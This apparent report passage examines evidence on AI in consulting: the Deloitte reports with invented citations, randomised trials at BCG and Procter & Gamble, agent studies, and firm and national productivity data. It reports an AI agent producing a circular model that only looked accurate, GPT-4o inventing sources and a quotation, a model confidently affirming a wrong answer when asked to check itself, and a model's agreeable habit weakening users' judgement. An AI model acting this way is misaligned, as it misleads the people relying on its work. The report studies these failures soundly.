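A language model with the same tendencies would be just as informative if the chief executive asked it once. If the chief executive rephrased the question and asked five times, and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one endorsement of an unwise closure would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. An endorsement would then leave the board's estimate at about 50%.

A board could solve this by writing the question itself and keeping a record of every answer. It could also test the model on past decisions whose results are known, which is difficult with a consultancy because its staff change and its reports are confidential. So the well-known firms may not always have more credibility than a model. But even a trusted model cannot be sacked, sued or called before a parliament when its advice goes wrong.

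### Who answers for a wrong report

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report, commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000, on a system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited some works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The corrected version disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

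In November The Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, found at least four false citations in a plan for the province's health workforce. Deloitte had written the plan for about C$1.6 million. Some of the citations credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte Canada stood by the recommendations and said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of citations.

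Neither government caught the errors before publishing the reports. Outsiders found them, and could do so only because the reports were public. Most consulting reports are private, so nobody outside the client will check their references. An invented reference is also one of the easiest mistakes to find, since a reader only has to search for the title.

The Australian case shows that hiring a firm gives a client some recourse when the work is faulty. The department had a contract with a named supplier, so it could get a corrected report and a partial refund. If it had taken the same text from a chatbot, it would have had little recourse, because the terms of such products usually disclaim accuracy and limit the developer's liability to roughly what the customer has paid.

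But a refund covers only the fee. If the supermarket pays €300,000 for advice to close a warehouse and then loses €30 million because the advice was wrong, a full refund returns 1% of the loss. The supermarket could sue for more, but it would have to show that the consultants were careless, and consulting contracts often cap the damages. The firm's reputation gives it a stronger reason to be careful, because future contracts depend on it. AI developers that send their own engineers to work inside clients also have reputations and sign contracts, so established consultancies are not the only firms that clients can hold accountable.

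Deloitte did not cut back on AI afterwards. In the same week that news of the Australian refund broke, it announced that it would make Claude available to its more than 470,000 staff. The clearest change in the Australian report was a note identifying the model the team had used.

Built In's *How Much Could Replacing Human Expertise With AI Cost You?* suggests making such notes compulsory in government contracts. Firms would have to disclose their use of AI and explain how they checked the results, although the article concedes that they could treat this as a formality. Baranov and Weatherburn's *From advisor to infrastructure* places the problem in a century of consulting history. It argues that scrutiny of consultants usually follows a scandal, and that governments and companies should make it routine. A contract could, for instance, require the firm to name the person who opened and read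 each source it cites.

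## How much do consultants gain from using AI?

Deloitte's decision to give Claude to its staff is worthwhile only if consultants who use AI work faster or better, even after counting the time they spend checking its output. To test this, researchers give an AI tool to a randomly chosen group and compare their work with everyone else's. Without random assignment, a difference might only mean that the quickest consultants were the first to adopt AI. Most of these trials tested chatbots. Trials of agents in consulting have only just begun, and the evidence on them comes mainly from small studies and similar jobs.

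### The jagged frontier

In the best-known trial, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and co-authors randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training in writing prompts. In one set of 18 tasks about a fictional shoe company, consultants proposed products for neglected markets, divided customers into groups and wrote marketing text. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and got higher marks from graders.

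Other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong answer, and the interview notes contained the information needed to correct it. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the training. On average, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

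Dell'Acqua and co-authors called AI's uneven abilities the "jagged technological frontier". AI does tasks inside the frontier well and those outside it badly. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it. A consultant who has just seen GPT-4 write an excellent market analysis therefore has little reason to expect it to fail on the next question.

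A rough calculation shows how much the mix of tasks matters. Suppose a 10-hour task costs a firm €100 an hour, and AI cuts the time by a quarter, saving €250. Suppose also that a wrong recommendation costs €10,000 on average. On a task outside the frontier, a 19-point rise in the chance of error costs:

0.19 × €10,000 = €1,900

If AI saves the same time on every task, a firm whose consultants use it for everything loses money once more than about 13% of the tasks (250 / 1,900) lie outside the frontier of what AI does well. If the consultants can identify those tasks, the firm can avoid this loss by not using AI on them.

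The trial appeared in the journal Organization Science in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). By then GPT-4 was long out of date. Agents that pass 95% of the consulting tasks in APEX-Agents might well handle the brand question. But AI's abilities are still uneven. Mollick, one of the trial's co-authors, still calls the newest models jagged, and Epoch AI's staff found that models good at coding and data analysis did badly at designing feasible experiments.

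### Newer models and faster work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 13 language models with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and screening rejected about 90% of applicants. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report on a planned expansion, analysing a statistical test and comparing suppliers' contracts. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission, and double that if an experienced professional in the same field graded it at least 5 out of 7.

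Participants with AI earned $1.24 in base pay per minute, compared with $0.69 for those without it. Since the base fee was fixed, this rise of about 81% mainly reflects speed. The average grade also rose, from 3.3 to 3.9. With bonuses included, earnings per minute rose by 146%, but that figure is hard to apply to a firm, because Merali's scheme doubled the pay for a submission that improved from 4 to 5, and a client would not pay twice as much for the better submission.

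AI helped far less on tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI users earned an additional $1.58 per minute, bonuses included, on analysis and writing tasks, but only $0.34 on the multi-step tasks, too little to distinguish from no gain. Participants had only a chat window, so they had to carry out the steps themselves. An agent that can open the spreadsheet and send the email would remove much of that obstacle, so the gap is better evidence about chatbots than about the tools of late 2026.

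Tasks took about 8% less time for each year later that the model was released, or two minutes less on a 25-minute task. But people's submissions did not get better with newer models, although the models' unaided work did. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. The pay scheme may have encouraged this, since a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5, but the average grade was 3.9, so many people stopped well short of the bonus. If consultants behave the same way, a firm that buys a better model will get its reports sooner, but the reports will improve only if the firm also changes how people work with the model.

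A trial in law offers some evidence that AI improves the quality of work as well as its speed. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, describes how the trial gave senior law students a reasoning model, a legal research system that looks up authoritative sources before answering, or no AI. Its author, who helped run the trial, thinks the evidence on whether lawyers work better with AI is starting to turn "decisively in AI's favor". Practising lawyers might gain less than students, however.

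### Consultants doing data science

A consulting firm could also use AI to give people work they were never trained for. BCG tested this with Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at OpenAI. In the trial, 480 BCG consultants completed two of three short data-science tasks, such as writing code to merge and clean datasets (BCG, 2024). For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists also volunteered to do the tasks.

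On the coding task, consultants with AI reached 86% of the data scientists' average score, 49 percentage points more than consultants without it. BCG's answer to whether AI can expand what workers are able to do was an "unequivocal yes." BCG employed the participants and sells advice on AI, so its enthusiasm deserves some skepticism, but a 49-point gap is too large to dismiss.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues are more guarded in their paper on the trial, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. An exoskeleton makes its wearer stronger only while they wear it. The researchers contrast this with reskilling, in which workers gain the ability themselves and can take it to another job.

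A consultant who has never merged two datasets may not know to look for double-counted orders, and may send the client a wrong total. A data scientist would probably check the total against the original records first. To sell such work safely, firms that give it to generalists therefore still need a specialist to review it, and the specialist's time reduces the saving.

### One person with AI or a team of two

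Consultants mostly work in teams, so a firm also needs to know whether AI can replace a colleague. The closest evidence is *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a study of staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, they spent a day developing ideas, such as new products or packaging, for real problems in their own business units. The published version analyses 791 professionals, while an earlier version included 776.

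The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Independent experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The table gives quality as the difference from people working alone without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The values in the other columns are the estimated effects added to the average for that group.

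| Who did the work | Quality | Average length in words | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0 | 381 | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | +0.24 | 412 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 886 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 925 | 15.0% |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations moves an average proposal from the 50th to about the 64th percentile of the first group. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, using half the total working time. Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI barely changed average quality. But pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, which matters more than average quality to a company that will develop only a few. Their estimated advantage over one person with AI in producing top proposals falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

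The proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as the others, and graders may have rewarded detail for its own sake. The researchers also put the pairs together at random, and they met by video call for a single day. Colleagues who have worked together for months may get more from each other. The trial is good evidence that AI can replace a second person in early brainstorming, but much weaker evidence about a team that has to divide up a three-month project.

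AI also made specialists' proposals more alike. Research staff working without it tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff marketing ones, but with AI both groups proposed a similar mix. A consultancy that puts a finance expert and an operations expert on one team to get different views might therefore need only one of them, or might lose the disagreement it wanted.

### What agents change

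Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company use an AI agent. Each had 30 minutes for an assignment from the company's hiring process, which normally allows several days. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out.

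Without guidance, the agent made up its own rule for which employees had left, then trained a model to predict the result from the same data. For example, it might count anyone who sends fewer than ten emails a week as having left, then predict departures from the number of emails. Such a model can score above 90% accuracy because it only reproduces the agent's rule, and it can't be used to tell who will resign. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

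Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how their model worked and graded the answers. The eight people with the most data-science expertise averaged 51% and the other twelve 22%. But only two of the eight experts produced a program that ran from start to finish with example results, while six of the other twelve did. People who understood their work well completed 30% of the required parts on average, compared with 76% for those who did not. Two designers completed everything and scored zero for understanding.

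Three of the eight experts also scored zero for understanding. One of them handed the work to three agents, didn't look at what they were doing and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

The study was not a randomised trial and had no group without AI, so it cannot measure how much the agent helped. With 20 people and half an hour, the measured differences between groups are rough estimates. The study is most useful for explaining how a gain in output can hide a loss of accuracy. A manager who counted completed assignments would have preferred the novices' work, even though most of it was wrong in the same way.

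*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports a randomised trial of an AI agent for IT administrators who manage rules about who may sign in to a company's systems, and under what conditions. The agent raised their accuracy by 48% on average and made them faster. Accuracy more than tripled on a task that required spotting missing protections across the whole set of rules. It rose less when administrators had to find rules they could merge, possibly because the test had so few rules that people could find the overlaps without the agent.

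The assignments probably explain much of the difference between these two studies. The administrators had an agent built for their job, and most of its suggestions could be checked against the rules, whereas nobody could check the attrition model against real departures. Consulting includes both kinds of work. H&Z's *From Gen AI to AI Agents* (2026), a consultancy's own test on consulting tasks, similarly concludes that agents are strongest in structured settings and general chatbots are more flexible where people need judgement. H&Z's summary gives neither figures nor the number of participants, so it is weak evidence.

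### Which skill levels gain most

In early trials, AI helped weaker performers most. In the BCG trial, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43% and those above average by 17%, according to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026). If a weaker consultant had scored 4 out of 10 and a stronger one 6, those gains would raise their scores to 5.7 and 7.0, narrowing the gap from 2 points to 1.3.

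Part of this narrowing may be an illusion, because the percentages compare people with their own earlier scores on a single task. Someone who had a bad day on that task will tend to do better next time, with or without AI, and someone who was lucky will tend to do worse. This would make the weaker group's gain look too large and the stronger group's too small.

Results from other jobs are mixed:

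- In software, three field trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company covered 4,867 developers. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026).
- A trial of 16 experienced developers working on their own mature projects found that early-2025 tools made them 19% slower. They had expected to be at least 20% faster.
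- In Alibaba's customer service, AI helped weaker staff, while top performers worked faster but served customers worse (*Generative AI in Action* (2026)).
- At Procter & Gamble, people who regularly developed products gained 0.43 standard deviations from AI when working alone, and those who did so less often gained 0.32. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the trial gives no sign that AI narrowed the gap.

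*Who the Agent Rewards* argues that who gains most from AI changed as the technology did. The assistants of 2023 supplied competent text that weak performers could not have written, so they narrowed the gap between weak and strong performers. Agents do more of the work but leave the person to frame the problem and judge the result, so they favor people who understand the work. The experienced developers are hard to reconcile with this theory, because they understood their projects very well and still lost time using AI. They may have had little to gain from a tool with less information about their code than they had.

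Time pressure could also explain some of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI evened out skill differences under a tight time limit but favoured experts when people had as long as they wanted. A junior consultant with an AI agent can produce a respectable slide deck by the evening. Two more weeks would help a senior consultant more, because the senior knows which of the deck's claims to investigate and the junior may not.

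There is good evidence that chatbots help less skilled consultants most on short writing and analysis tasks. The claim that agents help experts most is plausible, but no large trial in consulting has tested it. If both claims are right, juniors should gain most on drafts and seniors on whole projects.

### Do consultants stop checking?

Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere studied how 244 BCG consultants used GPT-4 on the same strategy task, in nearly 5,000 exchanges. They sorted the consultants into three groups. Cyborgs (60%) went back and forth with the model continuously, questioning and extending its answers, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Centaurs (14%) kept control of the analysis and used the model for selected parts. Self-Automators (27%) handed the task over to the model.

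According to Fortune (2026), Centaurs were the most accurate. Self-Automators finished fastest, but their recommendations were less persuasive than those of the Centaurs and Cyborgs. Some Cyborgs sensibly asked the model to check its own work, but its response supported the wrong answer so confidently that they believed it. Similarly, in the case interviews, agents that criticised their own answers did worse.

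The Centaurs' accuracy does not prove that their method works better, because the consultants chose how to work, and more capable ones may have been more inclined to keep control. The group was also small, at about 34 of the 244 consultants (14%).

At Procter & Gamble, many people kept more than three-quarters of the model's sentences in their final proposals. That is fine if the sentences are good, but people using AI also seemed to find it harder to judge ideas. Each person or pair listed five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI, alone or in pairs. Choosing at random would give 20%. The ideas chosen with AI were still better, because all five were better to begin with. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the model's habit of agreeing with people may have made them less critical, or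 that they may have thought less deeply about ideas they hadn't developed themselves.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked the AI's work. In Ma and colleagues' study, people who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their work was no better. How willing people said they were to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. A firm may therefore learn little by asking its consultants whether they check the AI's work, and would do better to review the work itself.

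#### Skills

Using AI to do a task is different from learning to do it, and the strongest evidence is about skills that people fail to gain. Ma and colleagues found that no novice noticed the circular reasoning in the model they had built, and only one in ten could explain which data it used. Fortune reports that the Self-Automators among the BCG consultants developed neither their subject knowledge nor their AI skills.

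These experiments lasted hours, so they can't show whether experienced consultants lose skills they already have. That would take months or years of repeated tests without AI. One data scientist in Ma and colleagues' study described how such a loss might start. After letting the AI build the whole analysis, the participant found it hard to go back and find problems because they had not built up a mental map of the data.

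Firms can try to slow people down. Katherine Kellogg, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management and co-author of the Cyborgs study, recommends training that lets employees build skills while they use AI. An MIT Sloan article also suggests interfaces that show how uncertain an answer is, or that make people answer a few questions before the conversation starts. These steps take time, so they would reduce the speed gain the firm bought the tool for.

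#### Similar ideas

In the 2023 BCG trial, the consultants who used GPT-4 had better ideas on average, but their ideas were more alike. In the Procter & Gamble study, the gap in quality between each person's best and worst ideas stayed about the same with AI. That is more reassuring, but it only describes the spread within one person's list, so it does not show whether different people using the same tool would give a client different suggestions.

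Similarity between AI-assisted ideas could matter more to a consultancy than to a manufacturer. If three competing supermarkets each hire a firm and all three teams start from the same model's suggestions, the supermarkets may receive much the same strategy. Graders who saw only one of the reports could rate it excellent, and the problem would become apparent only when all three chains opened the same kind of shop.

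### What short experiments leave out

The tasks in these experiments lasted from half an hour to a day. The full engagement in Mumbai took about 75 consultant days per plant, and much of that time went into winning over doubtful directors and adjusting procedures. A 25% gain on a written task would be a much smaller gain on such a project. A short trial would also miss effects that could build up over a long project. An early mistake can spread into later work, but consultants may also learn where their tool fails.

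Researchers also chose the tasks, which makes a fair comparison possible but leaves out the first part of a consultant's job, defining the problem. The shoe company's problem was already defined, and the brand question had a right answer, which real clients' questions rarely have. The Procter & Gamble experiment came closest to ordinary work because staff worked on problems from their own units, and the best ideas were good enough to enter the company's development pipeline. But it ended before anyone had launched a product.

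Graders are also an imperfect substitute for clients because they read many answers to the same question, don't know the company's history and never have to act on the advice. Even real customers' ratings can diverge from results. In Alibaba's trial, AI shortened conversations and raised customers' ratings, but did not detectably reduce the number who came back for further help. A consulting client might likewise be happier with a faster, better-written report but make no better decision.

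Finally, most trials compare AI with no AI, but many consultancies now have to choose between kinds of AI. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026), a trial registered in February, addresses this choice. A large company planned to randomly assign about 2,000 employees to different set-ups, including agents built with their own local knowledge, an agent built centrally and Microsoft's standard Copilot assistant. The registry entry contains no results. The plan allows ten days and measures the quality of task output, so the trial could show which tool a firm should buy, but not whether clients will be better off a year later.

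## Do individual gains reach the firm?

In controlled trials, consultants finish many single tasks faster with AI. But their firms sell whole projects, which also include interviews, meetings, reviews and waiting. The time saved on a project therefore depends partly on how much of it those tasks take up.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, and analysis accounts for 400 of them. If AI makes the analysis four times faster, it takes 100 hours and the project takes 700, or 70% of its former time. In general, if analysis makes up a share *s* of the hours and becomes *k* times faster, the project takes this fraction of its former time:

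1 − s + s/k

If analysis takes 40% of a project's time and becomes four times faster, the project takes 1 − 0.4 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, or 70%, of its original time. Analysis that is ten times faster would bring the figure to 64%. Instant analysis would bring it to 60%, so speeding up analysis alone can't save more than 40%. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

Each improvement in the model therefore saves less time than the last. Going from no AI to a fourfold speed-up saves 300 hours, while going from there to instant analysis saves only another 100. After the fourfold speed-up, other work takes up 600 of the remaining 700 hours, so a firm that wants to save much more has to shorten the interviews and meetings. The possible saving is even smaller for senior staff. The experienced consultants Mercor surveyed spent only about 12% of their week on quantitative analysis and research.

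The formula assumes that the other 600 hours stay the same. They could shrink, for instance if a smaller team needs fewer meetings, but they could also grow.

### Waiting, checking and rework

A project can use fewer hours without ending any sooner. If the client's steering committee meets every second Thursday, a team that finishes its analysis on Monday instead of Wednesday still gets its decision on the same day.

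Senior reviewers can cause a longer delay. *Queue & AI* (2026) examines how time saved on tasks affects a whole workflow when work competes for people's attention and sometimes comes back as rework. A standard formula from queueing theory illustrates the problem. If drafts reach a partner at random intervals and some take longer to review than others, the average time between handing in a draft and getting it back, in weeks, is:

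1 / (drafts the partner can review per week − drafts that arrive per week)

A partner who can review five drafts a week and receives four will return each in one week on average. If AI lets the team send 4.5 drafts a week, the average rises to two weeks, and at 4.8 it rises to five. If the partner has to send back one draft in five and reread it, even four new drafts a week require five reviews (4 / 0.8). That uses all the partner's capacity, so the backlog keeps growing.

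The best field evidence comes from software, where companies log every step. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work rose too little to distinguish from no change, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

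Much of that gap could arise because coding is only part of engineers' work. If they spend 40% of their hours writing code and do it 30% faster, their work takes about 91% as long as before (0.6 + 0.4/1.3), which allows only about 10% more output. But the researchers also found that the rest of the process had slowed. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes.

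Consultants can pass poor AI output to one another in the same way, and usually no log shows it. Suppose a consultant saves two hours by having AI write a long memo, then sends it to six colleagues who each spend 25 minutes working out what it means. The colleagues lose two and a half hours in total, so the firm loses half an hour, although the consultant would truthfully report saving two hours.

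### What happens to the saved time

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. The surveys covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, lawyers and financial advisors, but not consultants. Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

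Users saved about 3% of their time on average, which is a little over an hour in a 37-hour week, or 13 minutes a day. In theory, a firm with 100 such workers gains the equivalent of three full-time staff, but the time is spread across 100 people in amounts too small to staff a project.

The 2026 revision of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, has records up to December 2024 and a more cautious margin of 2%. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. Employers affected how much time workers saved. Where they encouraged chatbots, bought company versions and trained staff, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

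The Danish study did not measure what the firms produced, because its data on company finances end in 2022. If people do more work in the same hours for the same pay, the employer gains, but the gain does not appear in pay records. The study is therefore good evidence that chatbots had not changed pay or hours by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that employers gained nothing.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot that tracked how 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms worked over six months. Half received Copilot inside the software they already used for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

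Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, but a firm gets no extra output if staff use the saved time to work less in the evenings. Copilot mainly changed habits that people could change by themselves, and had little effect on those that required agreement with colleagues. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the tool, so they had little reason to play down its effects. But the trial covers Copilot's first year, when the product and its users were less capable than they are now.

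Senior managers report similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, which began in November 2025 according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. About 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives, including those at firms that did not use it, reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. People Matters gives the share that saw no productivity effect as 89%. If the other 11% all used AI, roughly one AI-using firm in six saw an effect on productivity.

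The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

Executives may also overestimate the gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at US firms. On average, they credited AI with a 1.8% rise in labour productivity in 2025, but a measure based on revenue per employee showed a rise of about 0.6%. AI may have improved quality in ways that revenue does not yet capture, or the executives may have been too optimistic.

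### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm around AI costs money before it brings any in. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, explains in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group why this distorts the statistics. Training people, redesigning processes and restructuring departments are investments, much like constructing an office building, but accountants usually record only the cost and not the asset. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and too high later, when the firm is using an asset that nobody counted as an input. On a graph, it dips and then climbs, like a J.

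A hypothetical consultancy sells 160,000 hours of work a year at €200 an hour, for revenue of €32 million. In its first year with AI, staff spend a tenth of their hours on training and new procedures, while AI makes the other hours 5% more productive. Revenue is 144,000 × €210, or €30.2 million. Revenue per hour worked, including the hours spent on training and procedures, falls 5.5% to €189. If the accounts valued the new procedures at €3.2 million, the value of the time spent on them, output per hour would instead rise 4.5% to €209. A few years later, the reorganisation is complete and every hour brings in €250. The accounts then show a 25% gain over the original €200, but they don't count the procedures that helped produce it.

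Syverson, who developed the idea with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, says that for other technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade. Weak figures in 2026 would be equally compatible with large gains later and with no gains at all, so a manager cannot use the theory to judge whether an expensive reorganisation is working.

Evidence from factories suggests that the early losses are real and not only a matter of accounting. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Stocks of half-finished goods rose and factories shed workers. Among the factories that survived, early adopters later grew faster, especially the younger ones.

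At older factories, about half of the productivity loss came from dropping management practices that had worked, much like the routines that consultants introduced in Mumbai. The study covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT, so its numbers don't apply to language models. The warning probably still applies, since a consultancy that replaces its old review procedures with AI could also lose something useful.

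### Which firms gain

Several studies from the second half of 2026 do find gains at the level of the firm. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured AI investment at US public companies by the number of employees with AI skills. Long (2026) reports their main results in *Fact of the Week*. At companies where the share of staff in AI jobs grew one standard deviation faster, sales per worker rose by 6.2 percentage points more from 2018 to 2024, and total factor productivity by 7.5 points more, or about one additional point a year. The researchers found no such link in the previous decade.

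They attribute the gains to what economists call organisation capital, the knowledge built into a firm's systems and procedures. By their count, 58% of AI jobs involve building it, compared with 31% of other jobs. *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, from the University of Maryland's Smith School, reports that the gains appeared gradually over several years, as the J-curve predicts. But hiring AI specialists involves more than buying chatbot subscriptions, and companies that hire them may differ from others in ways the researchers could not observe.

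Broader measures of adoption give less clear results. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large US companies with deeper adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. One possible reason is that less productive companies outside the technology sector find AI more attractive. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026), however, found that US firms performed better when they used AI more broadly. Two-thirds used it to help people with tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs.

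The largest gains so far are at small and young businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, uses JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 small firms. The $47,000 gain is for the first year, and firms at least eight years old saw none. Businesses that were already growing may have been quicker to pay for AI, which would exaggerate AI's effect.

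Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI into the software its sellers used to run their shops. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through more orders, and the smallest sellers gained the most. A tiny shop has few colleagues to coordinate and no review queue, and the platform had already paid for the integration. A consultancy has to coordinate thousands of staff, review their work and pay for the integration itself.

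Small firms may also take the gain by hiring less. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), from the Danish central bank, reports that by late 2025, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below their earlier employment trend than non-adopters. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. If these firms kept up their output, output per worker rose, but the paper does not measure this. A firm might also choose AI because it already plans to stay small. About half of the adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but their records end almost a year earlier, so the effect may have been slow to appear.

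### National figures

US output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If that difference lasted a decade, output per hour would be about 8% higher than if it had grown at the earlier rate.

AI probably explains little of the pickup so far. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, and points to the burst of new businesses and job changes after the pandemic as another possible cause.

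Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, separates AI's effect on spending from its effect on productivity. He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market boom that came with it. This added demand would exist even if no office worker had become faster. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), published in November, he describes the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large".

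In July, Furman estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019, as quoted in Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Output per hour grew by roughly 14% over that time, so AI would account for about one-thirtieth of the growth. Furman thought that most firms had not yet used AI on any scale, that some were less productive because they had hired people to work out how to use it, and that perhaps 10% had made large gains.

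#### The case that the data lag

Brynjolfsson, Syverson's co-author on the J-curve, argues that the large gains have started. In February 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, the economist pointed to a doubling of US productivity growth in 2025 and said that the country was entering the "harvest phase" of the curve. The economist Alex Imas, who had earlier seen no sign of AI in the national figures, changed position in March after a large upward revision, as Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

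Later data have strengthened their case. The government first estimated that productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised the figure to 2.4%. In the third quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours did not grow. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector, which includes software companies, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.

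The field studies are also old compared with the technology. The Danish pay records stop in December 2024, and the executives were reporting on three years in which most of their staff had only chatbots. If firms have been reorganising around agents since then, the J-curve implies that official figures understate what they are building.

But a single quarter's growth is noisy, and firms can raise output per hour for a while by working their people and machines harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working harder. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

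A better test is whether productivity has accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson found that it had, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Without retail, which sped up despite using little AI, the link was more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping an industry because it doesn't fit. There is good evidence that some firms have gained, but only weak evidence that the gains were large across the economy by mid-2026. We can learn little from it about the agents that firms adopted after that.

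### Consultancies' own claims

McKinsey has said that Lilli, its in-house AI assistant, saves staff up to 30% of the time they spend searching for and combining knowledge. This is the company's own estimate, not the result of a published trial against similar work without the tool, and it covers only one activity. In Mercor's survey, research took up about 4% of experienced consultants' working week, so a 30% saving would be around half an hour a week. A junior who spent a quarter of a 40-hour week on such work would save up to three hours.

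Companies usually estimate hours saved by asking users or by multiplying the number of uses by an assumed saving. If 10,000 people use a tool ten times a week and the firm assumes 15 minutes saved per use, it can claim to save 25,000 hours a week. If checking the output cuts the true saving to five minutes, the total is about 8,300. Users' own estimates are no more reliable. The experienced programmers who expected AI to speed them up became slower, and *Queue & AI* cites research in which people at work consistently overstated their own gains. To find out what it had gained, a firm would have to compare total hours, review time and the client's verdict with those of similar projects done without the tool.

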